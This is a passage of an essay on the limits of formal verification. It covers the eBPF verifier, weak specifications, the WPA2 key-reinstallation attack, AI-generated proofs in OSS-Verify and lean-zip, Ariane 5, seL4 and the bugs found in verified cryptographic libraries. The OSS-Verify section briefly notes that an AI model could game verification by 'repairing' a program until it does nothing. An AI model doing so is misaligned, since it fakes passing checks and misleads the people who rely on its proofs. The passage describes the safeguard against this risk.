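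Division was harder still, and research on verifying it lagged for years. Arm's divider works digit by digit in base 4, as the Pentium's did. Pouarz and Agrawal compared its remainder after each step with that of a simpler reference program, and they needed the circuit's designer to tell them how to translate one into the other. Preparing the division proofs took two months. The double-precision proof took 20 hours and did not yet cover the very smallest numbers. In 2023 another team reported proving double-precision division correct in seven and a half hours of computing, again by splitting the problem. Nobody could test every pair of inputs, yet these proofs succeeded with a method that takes exponential time in the worst case.

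Splitting a proof also finds bugs. In *Novel Paradigm in Formally Verifying Complex Algorithms*, KiranKumar, Puri and colleagues verified an Intel circuit for multiplying matrices one pipeline stage at a time and found two errors that simulation had missed. One appeared only if the running total was exactly zero and both new products were extremely small. But to complete the proof, they had to rewrite parts of the reference program, and they relied on its designer to confirm that the changes were harmless.

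### The eBPF verifier

eBPF is a system for running small programs inside the kernel of the Linux operating system, where an error could crash or expose the whole machine. Before a program runs, the eBPF verifier must establish that the program stays within its permitted memory and always stops. It has to do this while a user waits, whereas chip designers can spend two months on a proof. If the verifier cannot establish both properties, it rejects the program.

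*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example of a safe program that the verifier rejects. The program writes two records one after the other into an 800-byte buffer. The first takes up u bytes, where u is between 0 and 800. The second starts at byte u and is at most 800 − u bytes long, so it ends at byte 800 at the latest. But the verifier stores only a range for each value. For the second record, both the start and the length range from 0 to 800. The verifier does not track that a later start lowers the maximum length, so it adds the two ranges and gets an end point between 0 and 1,600, which can be past the end of the buffer.

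Programs that always stop and use limited memory can in principle be checked exactly, so Rice's theorem does not force this rejection. But Cai and colleagues consider it impractical to put a solver or a more precise analysis inside the operating-system kernel, because it would be slow and add a lot of code that everyone has to trust.

This imprecision makes extra work for programmers. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examines 72 changes that developers made to three popular eBPF projects because the verifier had rejected safe programs. In 27 of them, the developers had to restructure a program that exceeded the verifier's internal limits, usually by splitting it into smaller ones. Compiler settings can also affect whether the verifier accepts a program. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) shows a correct program of two short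 functions that the verifier rejects when the compiler's optimisations are off. The error message identifies where the check failed, but not the earlier point where the verifier lost the information it needed.

The eBPF verifier has also accepted unsafe programs, though rejecting some safe ones would be reasonable if it prevented this. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier analyses in which small inconsistencies in how the verifier tracks values led it to accept unsafe programs. These inconsistencies are ordinary programming errors, and no theorem makes them unavoidable. They account for a minority of the eBPF security problems collected in the paper, most of which arise later, while an accepted program is running and interacting with the rest of the system.

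Two recent projects let the user supply the missing argument. When the verifier gets stuck, it generates a formula that would be true if the program reached that point and broke the safety condition. A solver outside the operating-system kernel proves that the formula cannot be true, and a checker inside the kernel checks the proof. For the 800-byte buffer, the proof has 33 steps and relies mainly on the fact that u + (800 − u) = 800. Thousands of safe programs that the verifier used to reject can now pass. Safety then depends on the checker, which in one project is about 5,000 lines of unverified C. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in it, some of which would let an attacker use a forged proof to get an unsafe program accepted. They have since built a replacement and proved it sound in Lean.

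### Writing programs to be verified

The theorems concern arbitrary programs, but engineers can choose to write programs whose correctness is easy to prove. Advocates of provably safe AI make this point when critics bring up the halting problem, and it is a correct answer to Turing's and Rice's theorems. A language can allow only loops with a fixed number of iterations, so that every program in it stops. It can also require programmers to state why each loop ends and what each function guarantees, so that the machine only has to check those reasons, which is much easier than finding them. The seL4 and CompCert teams worked this way. Programmers who know why a program works can usually write the reason down, and those who don't know should perhaps not use the program in safety-critical systems such as aircraft.

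Even the Collatz loop is certain to stop if it has a counter that ends it after a million rounds, and proving this is trivial. But the new program may stop before reaching 1, and someone has to decide what it should do then. Making a program easier to verify often changes what it does.

Designing for verification also competes with other aims. Arm's engineers chose their multiplier for speed, size and low power, but its double-precision layout disrupted the proof. Pouarz and Agrawal had to compare part of it with a simpler circuit, then substitute that circuit in the proof. A slower multiplier would have been easier to verify, but a company that sells processors is unlikely to want one. Existing software is also hard to verify because programmers wrote most of it without proof in mind. KiranKumar and colleagues found habits so entrenched in Intel's reference programs that rewriting the programs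 was impractical.

The reply works best where somebody designed the system and understands it. A training process sets the numbers in a large neural network, and there may be no engineer who knows why the network gives the right answer and could turn that knowledge into a proof. Verifiers can't rely on asking the designer, the way Pouarz and Agrawal did for division. Such a proof may still be possible. Rice's theorem leaves open what one can prove about any particular system, so arguments from undecidability to the impossibility of AI alignment need more than that theorem.

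Even when a program is easy to verify, someone still has to decide which properties to check. eBPF was designed for verification, with a restricted language and a compulsory check, yet *Heimdall* (2026) describes nine classes of bug that pass the check. In one of them, a program copies more bytes than a piece of text contains, and so leaks whatever lies next to the text in memory. The verifier can confirm that the bytes fit into the space set aside for them, but it has no information about where the text was supposed to end.

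## Proofs of the wrong statement

A sorting program should return its input in order. Suppose the specification requires only that no item in the output is larger than the item after it. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no items in the wrong order. A verifier would correctly accept this program, as it would the absolute-value function that always returns 0.

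The obvious fix is to require the output to contain the same items as the input, but "the same items" is easy to define incorrectly. The table adds one condition at a time for the input 3, 1, 3, whose correct result is 1, 3, 3.

| Specification | A wrong output that meets it |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | an empty list |
| … and is as long as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| … and contains only values from the input | 1, 1, 1 |
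| … and contains every value from the input | 1, 1, 3 |

A sorting specification works if it requires the output to be in order and to contain each value exactly as often as the input does. For the input 3, 1, 3, the output must then contain one 1 and two 3s, and the only ordered arrangement is 1, 3, 3. The same reasoning applies to any list of numbers, so these two requirements determine the output completely.

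People usually want more from a sorting program than the right output, but a proof can cover those other requirements only if someone thinks to specify them. A program that tries every arrangement until it finds one in order meets the specification, but twenty items have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements, and checking a billion a second could take 77 years. The specification also allows the program to overwrite the original list. And if a shop sorts its orders by customer and then by date, orders from the same day may no longer be sorted by customer.

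### The Wi-Fi handshake

*Key Reinstallation Attacks*, published in 2017 by Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens, describes how to read traffic on networks that use WPA2, then the usual protection for Wi-Fi. The attack did not contradict a proof about WPA2 that researchers at Stanford had published in 2005.

When a phone joins a WPA2 network, it exchanges four messages with the access point (the network's radio station) to agree on a fresh key. The Stanford proof showed that nobody else learns this key, and that the phone and the access point are each communicating with the intended partner. When the third message arrives, the phone installs the key and starts encrypting its packets, numbering them from the beginning. To encrypt a packet, it computes a string of bits from the key and the packet number, then flips each bit of the data where the string has a 1.

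Using the same string twice is dangerous. If an attacker knows that a packet contains 0110 and sees it encrypted as 1100, the string must be 1010. If the phone then uses that string for another packet and the attacker sees 0011, that packet must contain 1001.

Radio messages often get lost, so if the access point does not receive the fourth message, it sends the third one again. A phone that followed the standard would then install the same key a second time and restart its packet numbers. An attacker between the phone and the access point could cause this by blocking the fourth message, and the phone would encrypt new packets with strings it had already used.

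The Stanford theorems remain true during this attack, because the attacker never learns the key and both sides are still talking to the right partner. But the model of the handshake did not include installing the key, so nobody could state in it that a phone must install each key only once. Cryptographers had also proved the encryption method secure as long as no packet number repeats under the same key, but nobody had proved that the handshake guarantees this.

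Windows and Apple's iOS escaped the main form of the attack because they violated the standard by ignoring a repeated third message. Changing them so that they could be proved to follow the standard would have made them less safe.

In 2020 Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger published *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, whose model does include key installation and packet numbers. They proved that the repaired protocol resists key reinstallation attacks. Formal methods could handle the problem, but only after someone noticed that the model had to include key installation.

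### Fuzz tests as specifications

Few programmers write specifications. OSS-Verify, a project by Anthropic and the verification company Theorem, gets around this by reusing fuzz harnesses, which many open-source projects already have. A fuzz harness is a short program that feeds a fuzzer's inputs into a library through a chosen sequence of calls. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 libraries.

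*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) explains how a harness becomes a theorem. A compiler combines the library and the harness into one program for RISC-V, a type of processor, and inserts checks that turn an invalid memory access into a crash. Software then joins this program to mathematical models of RISC-V and Linux and generates the theorem that, for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program ends normally, without a memory error or a failed check. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it. If Claude finds a real bug, it repairs the library and proves the theorem for the repaired version. An AI model could cheat by "repairing" a program until it does nothing, so the system penalises repairs and logs them for audit.

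Some harnesses check for more than crashes. A harness for a compression library may compress its input, decompress the result, and stop with an error if the output differs from the original input. The theorem then covers this property as well.

The project proved such theorems for 239 entry points, the places where a harness starts to run the library. Each theorem covers more than 2 to the power of 500 million possible inputs, far more than any fuzzer could try. Claude also found hundreds of bugs, including one in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files. According to РБК-Україна's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*, a Ukrainian news report, another bug, in an image decoder, appears only with an input of almost 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. The theorems don't cover inputs of 64 MB or more, though the project can raise the limit by generating a new theorem and repeating the proof.

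Lim and colleagues object that a fuzz harness makes a poor specification. Programmers write it to feed random data to a library efficiently, and it usually makes one fixed sequence of calls. Their example is a small library that reads a stream of bytes in pieces. The library stores the length of the stream and a position, which starts at 0 and moves forward with each read. If a caller requests more bytes than remain, the library should shorten the request, but it mistakenly compares the request with the length of the whole stream instead of the number of bytes left.

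The harness opens a stream, requests 64 bytes once and closes the stream. The read starts at position 0, where the whole stream is left, so the mistake makes no difference, the theorem is true and the proof succeeds. For example, a 50-byte stream yields 50 bytes, and a 1,000-byte stream yields 64.

Suppose another program opens a stream of 64 bytes and reads it in chunks of 40. The first read copies bytes 0 to 39 and moves the position to 40. Only 24 bytes remain, so the library should shorten the next request to 24. But 40 is less than 64, so the library leaves the request unchanged and copies bytes 40 to 79. The last 16 of these are past the end of the stream and may be unrelated data. Reading in chunks is a normal way to use such a library, but the theorem covers only programs that read once.

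The example illustrates how a bug could survive, but it does not show that one did. Lim and colleagues also examined 29 real libraries for which OSS-Verify has published proofs. On average, the fuzz harnesses call only 22.1% of the functions that each library offers to other programs. The share is 58% for the compression library zlib and 6.5% for cJSON, which reads a common data format. These percentages give equal weight to rarely used and essential functions, so they may exaggerate how much of a library's everyday use lacks a proof. They could also understate it, because a harness can call every function but in only one order and with one set of values.

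Lim and colleagues propose a different kind of harness, which turns its input into an arbitrary sequence of calls and skips only calls that break the library's rules, such as a read from a closed stream. AI agents work out the rules from the code and documentation, and the researchers review the result. These harnesses call 89.3% of the functions on average. The team also found new bugs in the libraries by using the harnesses for ordinary testing.

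The team has not proved the corresponding theorems and has released the harnesses as a challenge to others. The proofs will be harder because they must cover call sequences of any length. For the example library, a proof would have to show that the position never passes the end of the stream. The bug makes this false, because two reads of 40 move the position to 80 in a stream of 64.

These harnesses are also specifications, and they can be incomplete. Lim and colleagues intend their printed harness for the example library to cover every legal use, but it stores the length of each stream in a single byte, so no stream can be longer than 255 bytes, and it allows only one open stream at a time. It also replaces each requested length with its remainder after division by 64, so it never requests more than 63 bytes. The original fuzz harness always requested 64, so a proof about the new harness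 would not even imply the old theorem.

Anthropic agrees that its theorems are limited. As РБК-Україна reports, the company cautions that verified software can still contain errors. The dispute is mainly over which theorems are worth proving. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected this question to become more important once AI made proofs cheap, and Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, now consider specification and modelling the bottleneck. (They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that experts are still necessary.)

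### A restaurant's payment system

When a program depends on other systems, its specification must also describe what those systems might do. In *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, Dubray (2026) studied the payment software of his own restaurant in Kirkland, Washington. The till, the card terminal and a payment company called Finix must agree on whether a customer has paid. The till has no direct link to the terminal, so it checks the payment's status with Finix every two seconds.

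Two of the requirements were that no successful charge is lost and that the till never records a payment smaller than the bill. Claude, which had written the software, built a model of it and its surroundings, and a model checker called TLC searched the whole model. The model allowed for lost messages, repeated requests and customers who tap their card just as the staff cancel. Every requirement that TLC checked held.

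Dubray then added five more kinds of failure, one at a time, and each violated a requirement. One was partial approval, in which Finix approves less than the till requested. The software rejects partial approvals while it waits for the customer to tap, but it lacked this check when the approval arrived after staff had started to cancel, or when the software later recovered an unresolved payment. In two test runs with an emulator, a program that imitates Finix, it recorded charges of $16.80 for orders of $21.80 and marked the orders paid. TLC could find this error only because Dubray had thought to include partial approvals.

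The number of payment attempts in the model also mattered, because a double charge requires at least two. With two attempts, TLC found a way to charge a customer twice. The software declines a payment that is still open at Finix, the customer taps and the charge succeeds, and then the staff try again and the second charge succeeds too.

The emulator had a problem that model checking could not have revealed. When the till repeats a request, Finix replies with a reference to the existing payment. The software looked for this reference in the wrong part of the reply, and the emulator, which had the same origin as the software, put it in the same wrong place. A recovery procedure therefore worked in the emulator but could never run with Finix. Dubray discovered this with a single experiment on Finix's test service.

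Another requirement appeared in neither the code nor the model. A draft repair automatically refunded partial payments. But the till has no separate permissions for employees, so this would have let every employee issue refunds. The draft changed only when the restaurant's owner objected.

Dubray acknowledges that he audited his own system and that Claude models wrote the software, the formal models and the repair. All three may reflect other shared misunderstandings that the audit missed. Still, his main findings are errors in his own work, so he has little reason to exaggerate them.

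### Smith's argument

In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith argued that omissions like these are unavoidable. He began with a false alarm from October 1960, when an American early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The officers who assessed the report doubted it, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The radar had detected its own signals reflecting off the risen moon, a possibility its designers had not foreseen.

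Smith pointed out that designers must describe missiles, radar echoes and the sky in a limited set of terms before they can write a program about missiles. That description is the model, and both the specification and the program depend on it. A proof concerns only the program and the specification, so it cannot show that the model fits the world. Every model must leave most things out to be useful, but the machine acts in the world itself, where the things left out can still affect what happens. Smith concluded that computer scientists should say "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

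Nobody had proved the software at Thule correct, but a proof might not have prevented the false alarm. If the specification had required an alarm whenever strong echoes came from beyond the horizon and matched no known aircraft, a system that raised the alarm at moonrise would have met it.

The argument is sound, but how much it matters depends on the program. A sorting program works on data inside the computer, and the requirement that a list be sorted is already almost a mathematical statement. Compression is similar because people invented the file formats and wrote down their definitions. OSS-Verify's team had Claude prove that the zlib code in Linux follows RFC 1950, the published definition of its format, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET (*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, 2026). Missile warning is much harder to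 specify because the system must interpret whatever appears in the sky, and safe behaviour by an AI system is harder still to specify.

Smith's argument also counts against testing, since a test on an emulator depends on a model. The argument includes no estimate of how often or how badly models fail. Engineers cannot prove that a model fits the world, but they can compare the two and correct the model, as Dubray did. The officers at Thule did something similar when they checked the alarm against what they knew about Khrushchev.

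### Checking a specification

A specification is often much shorter than the program and far shorter than the proof. Two conditions determine the output of a program that sorts numbers, but the sorting algorithm TimSort is complicated enough that a bug in it went unnoticed for years. The harness in the stream example has nine lines, while a typical OSS-Verify proof has about 600,000. Kleppmann argues that writing a specification still takes expertise and careful thought but is much quicker than writing a proof by hand.

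Reviewers can therefore focus on the statement and leave the proof to the machine. The announcement *libshrincs a c implementation with a machine checked security proof* (2026) describes a library for a digital signature scheme proposed for Bitcoin, with proofs written mostly by language models. Its author also wrote a tutorial so that people who don't know Rocq can check the definitions and assumptions themselves. Reviewing the statement still takes work. FlashProve, a prototype for proving which AI model produced a given reply, exists as a paper, a formal protocol in Lean and running code. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the developers do not promise that the three agree, and that somebody has to check the Lean statements by hand.

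Specifications can be long. Dubray's requirement that no charge be lost takes a few lines, but it depends on 530 lines that describe the software and its surroundings, compared with 2,725 lines for the software itself. Lim and colleagues left out the cryptographic libraries OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, which each offer more than 2,000 functions, because a harness for either would be too large to review properly.

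Tools can also look for gaps in specifications. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) calls a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for every valid input, and weak if it allows more than one for some input. To prove strength, its tool writes a small program that calls the function twice with the same input, then uses Dafny to try to prove that the results are equal. Because Dafny ignores the function's body here, it can prove this only if the specification alone determines the result. By this definition, the full specification for sorting numbers is strong, while "the output is in order" alone is weak.

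To prove that a specification is weak, the tool makes small changes to the program. It keeps the changed versions, called mutants, that Dafny still accepts, and runs them to find an input for which a mutant and the original return different results. One function in the study calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high, but its specification requires only that the result is not negative. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462, but a mutant that always returns 0 also meets the specification.

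Silva and colleagues applied these methods to 3,910 functions from two collections that researchers use to evaluate tools for writing and assessing specifications. They found that 3,323 of the specifications, or 85%, were weak. The collections already had labels for strength, and 16.3% of these labels were wrong. People had assigned the labels in the smaller collection, and 19 of their 20 mistakes were weak specifications labelled strong. This suggests that people can't reliably find out what a specification leaves open by reading it.

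Most of these functions are small exercises, but larger verified systems have the same problem. According to Silva and colleagues, Fonseca and colleagues found that the specification of IronFleet, a verified system that runs on several computers, did not require it to carry out each request exactly once. They disabled the code that filters out repeated requests, and the altered system still passed verification. In a payment system, a change like that could charge a customer twice. The tool IronSpec found ten specification errors in six verified Dafny systems, and each error allowed an incorrect program to pass.

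A strong specification may still be the wrong one. If a programmer asks for descending order by mistake, the specification allows exactly one output, but not the one the programmer wanted. A route planner's specification can be weak and still good, because the planner can reasonably return any of several equally short routes. Strength also concerns only the results a function returns and the data it changes, so a strong specification for sorting would still accept the program that takes 77 years.

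Another method is to test the specification on examples. The verification firm Galois built CNnotator, a tool that uses a language model to write conditions for C functions that manage memory. As Galois' *Escaping Isla Nublar* describes, the tool then creates memory states that satisfy the conditions for calling a function, runs the function and checks at each stage that it handles memory correctly. This can expose conditions that do not fit the code. But if the code does the wrong thing, conditions that fit it will be wrong too.

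It is much harder to find a requirement that nobody has written down. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested how well Claude Mythos 5 could find 21 known bugs in which a program breaks a rule it should follow. When the model tried to prove informally that the code was correct, it found all 21 bugs if the researchers supplied the rules, but only eight if it had to infer them from the code. When it did an ordinary code review, it found 20 with the rules and 11 without. Because the researchers already knew which rule each bug broke, supplying the rules also gave the model a strong hint about where to look, which engineers checking new software don't have.

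## Assumptions at the edge of verified code

Even when a specification captures exactly what people want, a verified program can fail because the model behind the proof differs from the real system. With Math.abs, the difference is in the arithmetic. A model can also be wrong about the network, the disk, the available memory, the neighbouring software or the rocket that carries the computer.

### Binary search

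Binary search looks up an item in a sorted list. It compares the target with the middle item, discards the half that cannot contain the target, and repeats. If `low` and `high` are the first and last positions still being searched, the usual way to find the middle is `mid = (low + high) / 2`. Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls* (1986) argues step by step that a program with this line is correct. In 2006 Joshua Bloch, who had written the version in Java's standard library, reported that Bentley's program and his own had the same bug, which had gone unnoticed in his for about nine years.

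Suppose the list has 1.5 billion items and the target is the last one. At first `low` is 0, `high` is 1,499,999,999 and the middle is 749,999,999. The target comes after the middle, so `low` becomes 750,000,000. The next sum is 2,249,999,999, which exceeds the largest 32-bit integer and wraps around to −2,044,967,297. Halving that gives a new middle of about −1.02 billion. No list has an item at a negative position, so Java stops with an error, while a C program might read unrelated memory.

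Every step of Bentley's argument is correct if integers can be any size. The original line overflows only on lists of more than about a billion items. Hardly any computer could hold such a list in 1986, so the assumption was harmless then. It became dangerous as memory grew, even though the program stayed the same. Programmers can avoid the overflow by writing `low + (high - low) / 2`, which never produces an intermediate result larger than `high`.

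### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The official inquiry board, which reported that July, traced the failure to the inertial reference system, a computer with sensors that measures the rocket's movement. The rocket carried two identical units, one as a backup, and their software came largely from the older Ariane 4. The board reconstructed these steps:

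1. One part of the software aligned the sensors before lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running for a while afterwards, so that the countdown could resume quickly after a late hold. Ariane 5 had no use for this, but the function still ran for about 40 seconds of flight.
2. The function computed a value that depends on horizontal velocity. Ariane 5 gains horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4 early in the flight, so the value grew far larger than it ever had before.
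3. The software converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, which can be at most 32,767. The value did not fit, and the conversion raised an error that no code handled.
4. The unit shut down. Its designers had expected errors to come from random hardware faults, after which the backup could take over. But the backup ran the same software on the same flight, and it had failed 72 milliseconds earlier.
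5. The unit sent a diagnostic pattern to the main computer, which interpreted it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
6. The rocket turned sharply against the airflow. The forces tore the boosters from the main stage, and this triggered the self-destruct system.

The engineers had considered the danger in step 3 and identified seven conversions that might overflow. They protected four and left the other three as they were to save processor time, reasoning that those values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. That was true on Ariane 4, but the unit's requirements did not include Ariane 5's trajectory, so nothing prompted anyone to repeat the analysis.

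Nobody had formally verified this code, but a proof might have had the same weakness. A verifier would have required a precondition that the value stay below 32,768, and with that precondition the proof would have been valid on both rockets. However, somebody reusing the software can look up a written precondition and check it. The board concluded that testing the real unit against a simulated Ariane 5 trajectory would have exposed the error before the flight.

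### What seL4's proofs assume

The developers of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, publish a list of the assumptions behind their proofs. The main theorem is that the kernel's C code meets its specification. Further theorems show that a program can't read or change another program's data without permission.

The proofs assume that the processor works as documented and that a small amount of assembly code is correct. This code does things that C cannot express, such as saving one program's registers (the processor's working storage) before another program runs. The kernel must also manage the processor's caches properly, but the main proofs do not fully model the caches.

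Another assumption is that the boot code is correct. The theorems describe a kernel that has already started, and they assume certain things about how memory is set up at that point. If the boot code mistakenly left some of the kernel's memory open to an ordinary program, those assumptions would be false, and the theorems would guarantee nothing about that machine, even if the kernel ran correctly afterwards.

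A network card can often write to memory without going through the processor. The kernel controls what programs do on the processor, so its proofs give no protection against a card that overwrites the kernel itself. Engineers can forbid this kind of access, trust the software that controls the device, or use extra hardware that confines each device to its own region of memory. The main proofs also don't cover timing leaks.

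Later proofs have removed some assumptions. The first seL4 proof assumed that the C compiler translated the code correctly, but researchers have since proved that the compiled program matches the C code on some processors. Each proof applies only to particular processors and settings, so a company that changes either may be running an unverified kernel.

### Three distributed systems

A published list of assumptions doesn't show how often they fail. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) looked for failures in three verified research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers and has between 20,000 and 54,000 lines of code. The researchers read the code and ran the systems under a fuzzer that duplicated and reordered network packets, interrupted disk writes and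 produced spurious operating-system errors.

The researchers found 16 bugs. Eleven involved the connecting layer, the unproved code through which the verified program uses the network and disk. Two were in specifications and three were in the verification tools. In more than eight months of searching, they found no errors in the protocols, the rules by which the servers stay in agreement. The proofs covered the protocols, which are notoriously difficult to program.

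Most of the connecting-layer bugs came from ordinary misunderstandings about operating systems. Verdi treated each client request as if it had arrived in one piece, but a network may deliver only part of a request at first, and Verdi crashed when interpreting the fragment. Verdi also saved a snapshot of its data every thousand events, but it emptied the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost the data.

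Chapar's algorithm assumes that the network delivers each message exactly once, but the connecting layer used UDP, a protocol that may lose or repeat packets. Suppose a client stores "NA" under a name and then replaces it with "Request". A second client reads "Request" and stores a reply. If the network now repeats the first packet, the server applies it again and puts "NA" back. A third client can then read the reply but not the request that caused it, which Chapar was supposed to prevent. Chapar's developers answered, correctly, that the guarantee holds if the network has the properties in their model, but they had chosen UDP, which doesn't provide those properties.

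One crash began in code that came from the proved part of Verdi. When a server has been offline, another server runs a function that lists the entries it missed. The function calls itself once for each entry, and every unfinished call takes up memory, so the memory ran out when there were more than 500,000 missed requests. Verdi's proof was in Coq, which treats functions as mathematical objects that use no memory, so the proof did not cover this failure. Fonseca and colleagues attribute the bug to the runtime, the software that executes the compiled program. They think it would be hard to fix because the proof would have to account for memory use.

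For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems, all of which had protocol bugs. They attribute the difference to redundancy. A single mistake can make unproved code violate its intended property, but proved code can do so only if a matching mistake in the specification or the verifier hides the mistake in the code. They warn against comparing total bug counts, because the unverified systems have far more features and users.

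In the same reports, only 12 of the 555 bugs, about 2%, were in protocols, so proving the protocols alone would prevent few of them. Another 390 were in data storage and management tools, and proof would have to extend to those parts to make a large difference. IronFleet suggests that this could work, since it had the fewest unproved components of the three prototypes and the researchers found no bugs in its connecting layer.

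### Fuzzing a verified compiler

Six years earlier, Yang and colleagues had done similar tests on C compilers. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. If the results differed, at least one compiler had made an error. According to Fonseca and colleagues, Yang's team found more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 11 bugs in CompCert, the verified compiler.

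CompCert's wrong results came from its front end, which reads the C text and puts it into a simpler form. At the time, the proof began only after that stage. None of the errors came from the proved optimisations, the steps that rewrite a program to make it faster, although other compilers had many errors there. Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert, and by early 2011 they could no longer make its development version produce a wrong program.

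Another CompCert error was in the model of the processor that the proof relied on. To reserve a large block of memory on a PowerPC processor, CompCert produced an instruction containing a number too large for its 16-bit field. The proof didn't rule this out because the model set no limit on the number. The assembler, which turns such instructions into machine code, rejected the instruction, so the mistake never produced a faulty program. Later versions of CompCert extend the proof to part of the front end, but any proof about a compiler still needs a model of the processor.

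### A compression library in Lean

John Regehr (2026), one of the researchers behind Csmith, thought a recent experiment on lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, closely resembled his CompCert work. According to Lean (2026), a general-purpose AI produced lean-zip by converting zlib to Lean, and proved the code correct. One of the main theorems is that decompressing compressed data returns the original. The theorem first applied to data of less than a gigabyte, and a later version lets the caller choose the limit.

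*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes how Kiran Gopinathan tested the library in April 2026. He removed the theorems and documentation so that signs of verification would not lead Claude to give up early, then asked Claude to attack the code. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and wrote 48 malicious files modelled on known flaws in zlib. It found two bugs in almost 106 million runs.

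The first was an integer overflow in Lean's runtime, similar to the binary-search bug. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. A 156-byte ZIP file can list the size of its contents as 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the largest number that 64 bits can represent. Adding 24 to that number wraps around to 23, so the runtime reserves 23 bytes and then allows a read of up to 2⁶⁴ − 1, which can overwrite whatever lies next in memory. Every version of Lean 4 up to that month had this bug, so it could affect other Lean programs too. It did not make any of lean-zip's theorems false, because they are about the Lean code and assume that the runtime works correctly.

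The second bug was in lean-zip's archive reader, which no theorem covered. The reader tried to allocate as much memory as the size stated in the file, without checking it, so a tiny file with a stated size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) crashed the program. The ordinary unzip program first compares the stated size with the size of the file.

To Gopinathan, the remarkable result is that the Lean code itself had no memory errors. That is impressive for a compression library, but the theorems may not be the main reason for it. Lean's design prevents most memory errors in any program, verified or not, and even the unverified archive reader had none of its own. The round-trip theorem also covers only data that lean-zip has compressed, while most of the fuzzers gave lean-zip files from other sources. The experiment is therefore better evidence for writing software in a memory-safe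 language than for proving it correct.

### Verified cryptographic libraries

Cryptography is one of the main successes of formal verification. The company Cryspen promoted its cryptographic library libcrux as formally verified and offering "the highest level of assurance", according to Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026). *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs, of which nine were in unproved code and four in specifications and proofs.

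One of the nine was a 32-bit message counter in hpke-rs. After about 4.3 billion messages it returns to zero, and the library starts reusing message numbers under the same key, the mistake that the Wi-Fi attack exploited. Another was in libcrux's check of digital signatures under ML-DSA, a standard designed to withstand quantum computers. A signature contains a list of numbers, and in one variant each must be smaller than 130,994. A programmer had doubled one constant, so libcrux compared the numbers with 262,066 instead. The format can't represent numbers above 131,072, so the check could never reject anything. A dishonest signer could therefore produce signatures that libcrux accepted and other software refused.

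Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026) shows why no proof caught this. Cryspen's build listed 27 modules of the ML-DSA code for verification, mainly arithmetic and encoding. It listed the functions that create and check signatures separately, among modules it accepts without proof. The proofs covered many of the parts that are easiest to get subtly wrong, but a user who calls the library to check a signature also depends on the unverified functions.

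In the specification errors, the running code was right and the specification was wrong. ML-KEM, a related standard for agreeing on keys, shortens numbers to d bits and later expands them. To expand y, a program must divide 3,329 × y by 2ᵈ and round to the nearest whole number. Integer division rounds down, so programmers first add half the divisor, which is 2ᵈ⁻¹. The specification instead added 1,664, about half of 3,329, which is correct for the shortening step. With d = 1 and y = 0, it gives 832 when the answer should be 0. An attempt to prove that the code met this specification would have failed and exposed the mistake, but the module that links the two was also on the list that the build accepts without proof.

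The third of these errors was a false lemma (a minor theorem used in proving others) stating that certain 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4,095, all fit into a single bit. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) explains that the build skipped slow proofs by default and that no automated run in the repository switched them on. The project's status page still listed the module as fully verified.

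The last of the four was a definition of multiplication that returns x × x instead of x × y. Kobeissi's argument that it undermines every proof that depends on it may be too strong, because the solver uses only separate statements about multiplication, not the definition itself, and those statements are true of the processor's real instruction. The definition is still wrong, and nobody had proved that it satisfies those statements.

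Karthikeyan Bhargavan, a founder of the project, had answered the first reports before Kobeissi published these four. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) agrees that verified libraries have bugs and says the bugs are usually in unproved wrappers and machine-specific code. He admits that he wrote one of them, in code that never ran on his test computers. He describes libcrux as young and unfinished, with documentation of what has been proved about each part, and says that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code.

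His best evidence comes from the older library HACL\*. It has 245,000 lines of verified source code, from which a tool generates 135,000 lines for use in products such as Firefox and Linux. Another 1,800 lines are unproved. In nine years the developers twice found errors in the specifications, but users more often reported bugs in the 1,800 unproved lines. This is the developers' own account, though it fits what Fonseca and colleagues found as outsiders.

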